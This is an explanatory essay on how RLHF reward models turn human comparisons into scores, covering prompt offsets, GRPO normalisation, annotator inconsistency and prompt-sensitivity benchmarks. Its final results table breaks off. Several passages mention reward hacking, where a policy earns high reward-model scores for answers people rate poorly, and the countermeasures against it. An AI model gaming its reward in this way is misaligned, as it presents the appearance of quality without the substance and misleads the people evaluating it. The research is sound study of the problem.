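# Whether a reward model gives a stable training target, and when RLHF makes responses more consistent

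## The claim that reward models make responses more consistent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People pick the better response from each pair they are shown. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it gives a numerical score to any prompt and response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model until its responses get high scores. OpenAI set the standard recipe with InstructGPT in 2022 and used nearly the same one for ChatGPT (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). People often claim that RLHF not only raises the average quality of responses but also makes it more consistent, with fewer bad answers among the good ones.

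*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, makes the best-known argument for this claim. Even proficient annotators vary a great deal in how they write example answers, and a model trained to imitate those answers learns the whole range, including the badly executed tail. People are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two finished answers. A reward model fitted to such comparisons therefore quickly learns to give the tail low scores, and training against those scores removes it. The paper adds that imitation caps a model at the level of its best annotators, whereas people can judge writing they could not have produced.

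### The pipeline, followed through one prompt

One prompt in Llama 2's training data asks for a poem to help the user remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each. The annotator who wrote the prompt also wrote the answer, five rhymed couplets from hydrogen to neon.

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs like this to train a model that can already continue text. Engineers train it to predict each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the written answer. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 such examples. The training loss contains no term for how good an example is, so the model learns to imitate clumsy poems as well as fine ones, which is why it copies the tail of poor answers. Touvron and colleagues also had practical reasons to worry about written answers. Data from different annotation vendors led to markedly different models, and when they checked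 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's outputs were often as good as the human ones.

What comes out is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Ask for the poem again and a different poem appears. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy is equally likely to give any of four answers:

- A has ten correct lines in the right order, and they rhyme.
- B is correct and in order but has neither rhyme nor rhythm.
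- C is a charming rhymed poem in which nitrogen and oxygen have swapped places.
- D covers six elements and then drifts into prose about chemistry.

The next step is to collect preference pairs. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from two variants of the model, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way. Choosing between A and D is easy, but choosing between B and C is harder because one rater enjoys the rhyme and another checks the order of the elements.

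When Touvron and colleagues evaluated finished models, they measured how well people agree on such judgments. Three annotators rated each comparison for helpfulness on a seven-point scale. Their agreement was moderate, between 0.37 and 0.55 on a statistic where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest where the two models were close in quality. People may still agree more in these ratings than in the answers they write, but the paper gives no comparable measurement for writing, so the "arguably" in the argument is a real qualification.

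The reward model is a copy of the chat model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Engineers train it to score the preferred response in each pair higher, using a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. On new helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model scored the annotator's choice higher 80.7% of the time when the annotator had marked it "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better", and 54.7% for the closest pairs, where random guessing would get 50%.

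This pattern fits the argument about the tail fairly well. An answer like D loses its comparisons by a wide margin, and the reward model is most reliable when margins are wide. We can be much less sure that it orders A, B and C correctly. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the reward model ranks the charming poem with the mistake above the dull correct one.

| Answer | Score | Chance before reinforcement learning | Chance after |
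|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and rhymed | 2 | 25% | 70% |
| C: rhymed, two elements swapped | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| B: correct, no rhyme | 0 | 25% | 9% |
| D: six elements, then prose | −3 | 25% | 1% |

Reinforcement learning produces the last column. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm moves probability towards the ones that score well. In the notation of Lambert, slightly simplified, the aim is

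$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y a response, r the score, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. It takes the policy's own responses and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference policy. The weight β sets the price of moving away: a large β holds the policy near its starting point and a small one lets it chase the score.

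In the example, the average score rises from 0 to 1.57, and the KL divergence is about 0.55. Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.0055, which is tiny compared with the gain of 1.57. The divergence can grow far larger for real responses, which are hundreds of tokens long. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty kept training stable and reduced reward hacking, their term for high scores from the reward model on answers that people rate poorly.

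Meta did not use this objective from the start. In the earlier rounds it used only a simpler procedure, which was to sample several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and fine-tune on it. The model was improving overall, but its third version, tuned only on samples from the second, got worse at composing rhyming lines in poems, which is very much the sort of prompt followed here. The team noticed this by reading the outputs. Adding the best samples from all the earlier versions fixed it.

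### What the plot of scores measures

As evidence for the disappearing tail, Touvron and colleagues plot the distribution of responses for successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, from the supervised models to those trained with RLHF. The curves move to the right in later versions, which they interpret as the worst answers being progressively removed.

The horizontal axis is the reward model's score, which training is meant to raise, so a shift to the right shows that the optimisation worked. Whether human-judged quality moved in the same way depends on how closely the score tracks quality, especially at the low end. In the invented table, the score distribution improves substantially, but one answer in five still teaches the elements in the wrong order.

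Meta's team had grounds for trusting the score. They asked three annotators to grade answers on a seven-point scale and found their reward models well calibrated against the grades. They also cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. To guard against this, they tracked a second reward model trained on a broad mix of public preference data, and the two models' scores had not diverged. When GPT-4 replaced their own reward model as the judge, Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT shrank, though it still won more than 60% of comparisons. These checks make it unlikely that the improvement was an artefact of the score. However, they cover only the average and the general fit between score and rating. None of them compares the spread of human ratings before and after training.

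Another limitation of the plot is that each curve pools a model version's responses to different prompts. The left end could thin out because the model no longer writes a bad poem one time in four, or because some type of request that always went badly now always goes well. Both are improvements, but only the first makes responses to the same request more consistent.

### What "stable" and "consistent" can mean

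Calling the reward model a stable target may mean that its scores are reproducible. A model refitted on the same comparisons with a different random seed should still score poem A above poem C by about the same margin. If the order flips, part of what the policy learns comes from chance in one fitting run, and a second laboratory following the same procedure would end up with a different policy.

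It may also mean that scores are comparable across prompts, so that a 2 for a poem stands for the same quality as a 2 for tax advice. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how an Amazon team trained an open model, gives good reason not to assume this. The team ran one reward model on three public collections of human preferences. In the collection with the longest answers, the responses people had rejected averaged 12.08. In the one with the shortest, the responses people had preferred averaged −4.23, about 16 points lower. The team warns that scores from different datasets have no shared zero. When a curve pools scores from many prompts, some of its width can come from such differences.

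A stable target may also mean one whose score keeps tracking quality as the policy changes. A reward model fitted to the clumsy poems of an early version has to judge the polished ones of a later version, which may fail in ways that no annotator has yet seen. Touvron and colleagues warn that accuracy can degrade quickly under this shift. They collected comparisons in weekly batches and, before each new round of tuning, gathered fresh ones on the latest model's responses. This conflicts with reproducibility, because Meta kept the score accurate by repeatedly replacing the reward model that produced it. On this account, a reward model frozen throughout training would have scored responses consistently but become less accurate as the policy changed.

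In the Llama 2 argument, "consistent" most naturally means that repeated answers to one prompt are of similar quality. To measure this, one could ask for the poem twenty times, have a careful reader grade all twenty, and see how far the grades spread. Statisticians call this spread within-prompt variance.

Consistent quality across prompts is a different property from consistent quality on a single prompt. A model might write the periodic-table poem well every time and fail every time at a poem about the planets. It might also do well on the original wording and badly when a user asks for "a rhyme for elements one to ten", although the two requests mean the same thing. Between-prompt variance is the variation in average quality from one prompt to another, so repeatedly sampling a single prompt can't reveal it.

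Responses can also be consistent in content, meaning that they are similar to one another, whatever their quality. Touvron and colleagues measured this separately, using the overlap in wording among 25 responses to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts. After RLHF, the answers to factual prompts converged, while those to creative prompts kept more of their variety. Similar content is different from even quality, though the two are easily confused. A policy that writes twenty different poems, all of them correct, is as even in quality as one that returns poem C word for word on every request, and it is far more useful because poem C misleads every student who uses it.

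### Where reward models are in use in 2026

In early 2023, RLHF was nearly a synonym for everything done to a language model after its initial training on text. By Lambert's account, it is now one component among several. The largest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. Developers use such checks wherever they have them, so learned reward models are now used mostly for open-ended work, such as conversation, advice and creative writing, where there is no definite answer to check. The periodic-table poem falls in between, because a program could verify the order of the elements but could hardly tell whether the verse is any good.

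Amazon's recipe has eight stages. Reinforcement learning against a learned reward model comes last, because Chang and colleagues consider that reward the most vulnerable to gaming and wanted to optimise against it for the shortest time. They hired no annotators and used an openly available reward model to score responses to 75,815 prompts from a public dataset. Most of their trials with other prompts went badly. A more varied and complex collection was hard for the reward model to score reliably, so reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. For a similar reason, they excluded prompts that have intricate constraints or call for tool use. They state that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

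Within those limits, the stage improved results on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark on which another language model judges open-ended answers against those of a fixed baseline. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Each figure is an average over prompts, so a 14-point gain could come from improving the model's worst answers or from improving answers that were already decent.

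Larger laboratories have kept the reward model but changed its form. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage that sends each sample either to an automatic verifier or to a reward model. For conversation, NVIDIA also trained a specialist "alignment teacher", mainly with RLHF and partly on newly collected human preferences, and then trained Nemotron 3.5 Super to match that teacher's word-by-word probabilities on chat prompts. The reward model is generative, meaning that it is a language model that reasons in text before it grades. It compares every response with one fixed response to the same prompt from another company's model, Gemma 4, and the final reward is the mean of its grades on several criteria. The fixed response gives each prompt a reference point, which a score given without a comparison lacks. But if Gemma's answer is poor, a response can earn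 credit for beating it without being good.

DeepSeek has moved further from the 2023 design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer uses reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it writes rubrics and the policy itself grades the responses, with reinforcement learning improving both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports very robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations. Because the judge and the policy share one set of weights, each update that changes how the model writes poems can also change how it grades them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, still lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers.

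## How comparisons become a score, and what the score leaves open

An annotator who picks one poem over another supplies a choice and no number. To get scores out of choices, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. The chance that the first response wins is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Lambert writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score, which gives

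$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring response, and if they differ by 2, 88%.

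Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model currently gives the charming poem with two swapped elements (C) a score of 1 and the correct poem without rhyme (B) a score of 0. These scores imply a probability of 0.73 that an annotator will pick C. If an annotator does pick C, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If an annotator checks the order of the elements and picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The strength of each correction equals the probability the model gave to the poem the annotator rejected, so a vote for C widens the score gap with a strength of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. The corrections balance when 73% of annotators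 vote for C.

More generally, if a share q of annotators prefers one response, the gap between the two scores settles at log(q/(1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds. If annotators are unanimous, the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued. Engineers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, so the gap between an excellent poem and a hopeless one depends partly on when they stopped training.

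### Prompt offsets

The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every score for that prompt:

$$\big[r(x,y_c)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_r)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

Adding the same constant, or prompt offset, to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. A reward model that scores poems A and D at 2 and −3 fits the annotations as well as one that scores them at 12 and 7, because the gap is 5 in both cases. No number of comparisons can therefore determine the prompt offset.

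The offset does not matter for several uses of the score. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so it picks the same response whatever the offset. The offset also cancels out of any advantage computed within a prompt, which is a response's score minus the average score of the other responses to that prompt. Nor does it change the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective.

Problems arise when a procedure compares scores from different prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Five responses can be chosen for further training by taking the best one from each prompt or by taking the five highest scores overall. In this example, the second method selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.3 to all the fifth prompt's scores doesn't make any response better or worse, and the best response to each prompt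 stays the same. But the overall selection now contains two responses to the fifth prompt, only one to the third, and none to the first.

Thresholds have the same weakness. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores express relative preference, not intrinsic quality, which makes it hard to choose a threshold for acceptable answers. In *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select responses across prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) set a threshold for each of six reward models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. On the other half, these thresholds kept between 26% and 35%. On the successor collection, HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. The responses in the two collections come from different sources, so some of that increase may reflect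 a real difference in quality.

Offsets can widen a pooled histogram, as they seemed to in the Rufus-Air scores, and they also distort mixed training batches. For example, a batch might contain the four poems, scored 2, 1, 0 and −3, and four pieces of tax advice with the same spread of quality but an offset of 10. The variance of the eight scores would be 28.5, of which 25 comes from the offset. A histogram would show two humps, which a reader could easily mistake for good and bad answers.

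Many training systems also "whiten" rewards by shifting and scaling them to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Whitening this batch as a whole gives even the best poem a negative value (−0.56) and even the worst tax advice a positive one (0.37). Over enough samples, the effect of the offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out, because training can't raise or lower the probability of every response at once. With few samples per prompt, it cancels poorly and adds noise. Whitening also divides rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch, 5.34, although the spread within each prompt is only 1.87. This shrinks the differences between poems to about a third of what they would be if each prompt's rewards were scaled separately.

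### What the learned offsets contain

The comparisons don't determine the offset for each prompt, so a trained reward model's offsets might be arbitrary, in which case subtracting them would do no harm. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For every prompt, two small language models wrote twelve new reference responses. The researchers averaged the reward model's scores for these references and subtracted the average from the scores of the four rated responses, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt. They then kept the top-scoring 30% of rated responses across all prompts and checked their human ratings.

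Subtracting the offsets made the selected responses worse for all six open reward models, lowering their average score by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Before the subtraction, these averages ranged from 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection, so the worst-affected model lost most of its advantage over chance. For two proprietary models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the average fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points. The offsets evidently carried information about which prompts had good answers.

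The two largest losses came from reward models trained only on pairwise preferences, where the training objective doesn't constrain the offset. A likely explanation is that one network scores all prompts. If it learns from pairs to score complete answers higher, it will do so for every prompt, and a prompt whose answers are all complete will get higher scores overall.

Estimating the offset from only twelve references adds noise, which accounts for some of the loss. When the researchers used a prompt's other rated responses as the baseline, the loss shrank as they included more of them. Extrapolating to an unlimited number still left a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points, though this assumes a simple relation between noise and loss. They also estimated from the data how much of the reference average to subtract, and for nearly every model the best amount was none.

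A second experiment changed the training itself. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on groups of four rated responses to the same prompt. With r for the scores, h for the human ratings and e = r − h for the errors, the usual squared-error loss on a group splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

The first part concerns differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second ties the prompt's average score to its average rating. One version of the model was trained with the correct averages. Another was trained with averages shuffled between prompts, so the poem prompt might get the tax prompt's average. A third was trained without the second part, which leaves the offset as unconstrained as it is under Bradley–Terry. All three started from the same base model and used the same data, number of updates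 and random seeds.

On 1,123 new prompts, the larger of two model sizes (1.7 billion parameters) selected responses rated 0.118 points higher when trained with correct averages than with none, and 0.111 points higher than with shuffled ones. The smaller size showed similar differences, and the sign was the same for every seed. The version trained with no averages selected lower-rated responses across prompts than the version with correct averages, but it was the best at ranking two responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%. In a separate comparison on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a model of the larger size trained with correct averages selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

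Standard benchmarks for reward models mostly test how well they rank responses to the same prompt. But in the selection experiment, better ranking within prompts could have raised the ratings of the selected responses by only about 0.05 points, while better choices about how many responses to keep from each prompt could have raised them by 0.36 to 0.48.

Raw scores still don't measure quality on a common scale across prompts. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores, but almost none of the variance in people's ratings once variation within prompts was removed. Much of the offset a model learns for a prompt therefore doesn't reflect human judgement. It is also unclear how much a policy benefits from better selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned some models on preference data filtered with raw scores and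 others on data filtered with centred scores, and two judges could not tell the resulting models apart.

One remedy is to collect some absolute labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that predicts a distribution over a fixed set of ratings. Labels of good, normal or bad anchor the top, middle and bottom of that range. Adding the labels changed the average score on four reward-model benchmarks by less than one point in either direction. These benchmarks largely test ranking, where an anchor makes little difference, so a small change is about what one would expect.

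### What a gap measures

The comparisons determine the scale of the scores, unlike their offset, because doubling all the gaps between scores would change the predicted probabilities and therefore the loss. But that scale depends on how often annotators agree, which is only loosely related to how much better one answer is than another.

If 19 of 20 annotators prefer a clean copy of poem A to a copy with a spelling mistake, the score gap is log 19, or 2.94. If 60% of the same annotators prefer the charming poem C, with its swapped elements, to the correct poem B, the gap is 0.41. The spelling mistake produces the larger gap because it is easy to spot and almost everyone dislikes it, but the swapped elements would do far more harm to a student who wants to learn the elements.

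With a KL weight β of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e raised to the gap between their rewards, which is 2.7 for a gap of 1 and 7.4 for a gap of 2. In the example, the odds of the clean copy rise 19-fold and those of poem C by only half. At the much smaller β that Meta used for Llama 2, the ideal policy would almost never produce the worse answer in either case, but the initial training pressure is still about seven times as strong for the spelling mistake. Training therefore changes responses soonest and most on prompts where annotators agree.

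If people are split over which poem is better, a weak push may be all that the evidence justifies. But this holds only if the gap accurately reflects how much people agree, which is an empirical question. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) converted the scores of many reward models into probabilities for RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a model must find the best of four responses. They grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often it was right. Models whose scores worked well as probabilities also tended to be accurate, but the match was imperfect. It was closest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in the latter two because small errors there can ruin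 an answer completely. Putting the elements of a poem in the wrong order looks like that sort of error.

### Dividing by the spread within a prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced, removes both the offset and the scale. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

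$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The four poems, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3, get advantages of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Multiplying the scores by ten or adding a hundred to them doesn't change the advantages. Strong agreement among a prompt's annotators can therefore no longer make that prompt dominate training.

But the division also erases real differences in spread. Suppose that later in training the policy writes four good poems, with scores of 2.02, 2.01, 2.00 and 1.97. Their advantages are again 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60, so training pushes the last poem down as hard as the one that broke off after six elements. If the reward model cannot reliably detect differences of 0.03, that push is noise. This weakens the case that RLHF will even out quality, because the closer a prompt's responses are in score, the more the division magnifies their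 differences.

Most of the debate about this step concerns a simpler setting, in which a program marks answers right (1) or wrong (0). If the policy solves a question with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when the question is very easy or very hard. Dividing by it gives those questions extra weight, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. They note that reinforcement learning usually normalises over a whole batch, which would not reweight questions against each other this way.

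*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out exactly what the division does when groups are large. Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate p. GRPO in effect raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, so that a small improvement on a question counts with a weight of

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10%, and 10 at 1%. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every question, so they differ in what the policy learns first.

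Real groups are small, which limits the distortion. With eight responses, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33, from a single success or a single failure, so the weight stays between 2 and about 3. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. This happens 92% of the time for a question with a 1% success rate. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that in five training runs with groups of eight, the average weight among groups that contributed an update was 2.84 for the hardest questions and 2.43 for easy ones, a modest bias of 17%. With scores from a reward model, however, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero, for example when four poems get nearly equal scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make the updates unstable.

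In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards. They treat the division as a way to choose the step size. Large steps overshoot when the slope of an objective changes quickly. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the rate of this change on a question is at most a constant times the variance of its rewards. Larger steps are therefore safe on questions with little variance, and the division produces them. Under further assumptions, chiefly that learning from one question does not disturb another, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than the version without the division as long as the average standard deviation is below 0.4.

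In their experiments on mathematics problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly in the middle of training, when questions differed most in variance. With 7 billion parameters, the results with and without it were statistically indistinguishable. Lambert adds a practical argument for the division, which is that Dr. GRPO gives less weight to a question that only one response in the group gets right, and that may be just the question worth learning from.

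In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, dropping the division improved how faithfully an 8-billion-parameter model expressed its uncertainty, by 0.06 on average across tasks. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the division does not remove a bias in the advantages, which arises because groups with identical rewards drop out. If the policy solves a question 10% of the time, the groups of eight that remain have an average success rate of about 18%, so the baseline understates the question's difficulty.

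None of this settles whether to divide learned scores by their spread, because the proofs assume rewards of 0 or 1, whose spread depends only on the success rate. The spread of a reward model's scores reflects real differences in quality as well as annotator agreement and error. Dividing by it is reasonable when prompts differ mainly in how strongly annotators agreed, but harmful when they differ in how much their responses really vary in quality.

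### How steady the annotators are

If the size of a gap records agreement among annotators, its meaning depends on whether their answers express settled judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these answers often don't. They cite decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can change the answer.

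To measure inconsistency, the researchers used text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts they saw. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

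The PluriHarms figure needs some care because it rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers' own analysis found that four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. Different ratings for those four may be correct. Raters still disagreed with themselves a lot on the three pairs that mean the same thing, where 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the labels depend heavily on who supplies them, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. An annotator who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent and would pass the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues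 leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

These are also ratings of single items, whereas a Bradley–Terry model learns from comparisons. If a generous mood leads someone to add 30 points to every answer, the extra points cancel when that person compares two answers side by side, much as a prompt offset does. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct, and that people's judgments are probably stable when the difference in quality is clear. They are mainly concerned with value-laden or ambiguous questions. The difference is clear when a complete poem is paired with one like D.

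Random answers would also be unlikely to reverse the preference in such pairs. If 95% of annotators prefer the complete poem and a fifth of all votes are replaced by random choices, its share falls to 86% and the score gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.82, but the complete poem still wins easily. A bias in one direction, like the one in the harm ratings, is more serious because it can reverse a close result, and collecting more votes from the same annotators will not average it out.

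## How scores respond to changes in the prompt

A reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, and a good one uses both. Poem A, the correct and rhymed poem about the first ten elements, deserves a high score. If the user had asked about the first ten US presidents, the same poem would be useless and its score should drop sharply. If the user had asked for "a rhyme for elements one to ten", the poem would be just as good and its score should barely change. Reward models make errors in both cases to some degree, leaving some scores unchanged when the prompt's meaning changes and shifting others when only the wording does.

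Both faults are easier to see if we split a score into three parts:

$$r(x,y)=c(x)+f(y)+m(x,y)$$

Here c(x) is the prompt offset. The prompt-free part, f(y), is the part of the score a response gets under any prompt, such as credit for fluent sentences or a friendly tone. The match, m(x,y), is the part it gets for suiting this prompt. The offset cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared, so the policy learns from f and m.

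### Similar questions with different answers

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces Contrast Instructions, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model matches answers to the right prompts. Each item pairs two prompts that look alike but need different answers. In one item, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, which describe inks, and the second asks for those in additive models, which describe light. The answers are cyan, magenta and yellow for the first and red, green and blue for the second.

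Call the prompts x_A and x_B and their correct responses y_A and y_B. Response consistency is the share of items in which the reward model, given one prompt, scores the right response above the other one:

$$r(x_A,y_A)>r(x_A,y_B)$$

Instruction consistency is the share in which it scores a response higher under its own prompt than under the other prompt:

$$r(x_A,y_A)>r(x_B,y_A)$$

Guessing gives 50% on both. But a reward model can also get 50% while reading the prompt, as these invented scores show:

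| Prompt | "Cyan, magenta and yellow" | "Red, green and blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive colours | 1.5 | 0 |
| Additive colours | 3 | 2.5 |

Matching the prompt adds 0.5 points to an answer's score. "Cyan, magenta and yellow" also scores 1 point more than the other answer under either prompt, and both answers score 2 points more under the additive prompt. The model therefore ranks the answers correctly for inks but wrongly for light, and only one of the two answers scores higher under the prompt it correctly answers. A result near 50% means the effect of matching is small compared with the other two effects, though it may still be above zero.

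Shen and colleagues drew their items from four public collections, covering Stack Exchange questions, translation, news summaries and reworded tweets. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the human preferences in each collection. Across the four, the models averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency. The human baseline, a majority vote of three of the paper's authors on 100 items, was 82.8% and 81.7%.

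The 49.4% for instruction consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because this measure compares scores from two prompts and a low result could come from their offsets alone. Offsets can't explain the result for response consistency, which was hardly better. Yet the same reward models picked the preferred response in 75.6% of ordinary test pairs. Both responses in an ordinary pair were written for the same prompt, so a model can often identify the better one from its general qualities, without taking into account exactly what the user asked.

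Two remedies added no training compute: replacing words in the training responses with synonyms, and averaging each score with the scores of similar training examples. They raised the two measures to only 57.3% and 54.1%. Fine-tuning on examples in the benchmark's own format raised them to 64.2% and 62.9%, though the paper calls this comparison unfair. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose by one point, to 76.6%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the gains on the other two measures.

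### Whether the policy benefits

Shen and colleagues tested whether this matters for the final model by training one policy against the standard Stack Exchange reward model and another against a version fine-tuned on contrasting pairs. Human raters judged the answers to 500 new questions, giving 100% for yes, 50% for partly or unsure, and 0% for no.

| Reward model used in training | Relevant | Useful | Factual |
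|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Fine-tuned on contrasting pairs | 92.2% | 57.8% | 50.0% |

The second policy also scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. It scored 3.89 against 3.44 on single questions and 3.18 against 2.39 on longer exchanges.

One question was whether a speaker can ask for "a lemonade". The policy trained with the standard reward model answered that the word is uncountable and can't refer to a single glass, then recommended a sentence for ordering "a lemonade". The other policy explained that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade. Shen and colleagues observed that the first policy's answers tended to become less useful as they went on.

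It makes sense that relevance did not change. A policy starts from a model that already writes about the right subject, and the KL penalty keeps it near that model, so the reward model seldom has to reject an off-topic answer. The gain in factuality of less than one point is more surprising. Confusing additive with subtractive colours is a factual mistake, so a reward model that was better at catching such confusions should have helped more.

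The gain in usefulness is statistically significant across questions (p < 0.01). But the experiment apparently had only one training run per reward model, so the test doesn't measure how much the gap would vary with new seeds. The second reward model was also trained on different examples, which may have changed more than its consistency. The experiment makes a benefit plausible but doesn't reliably estimate its size.

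### Newer reward models under the wrong prompt

The near-chance results of 2023 no longer hold for open reward models in general. In the *Poolwise* study, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored HelpSteer2 responses with other prompts replacing the originals. The table gives the ranges for their six main reward models, in standard deviations of each model's original scores.

| Replacement prompt | Average fall in score | Original prompt scores highest |
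|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 1.1 to 3.7 | 88% to 99% |
| Three related tasks that ask for something else | 1.1 to 2.6 | 94% to 97% |
| A broader question that contains the original | 0.7 to 1.2 | 90% to 95% |
| A narrower question within the original | 0.7 to 1.3 | 69% to 79% |

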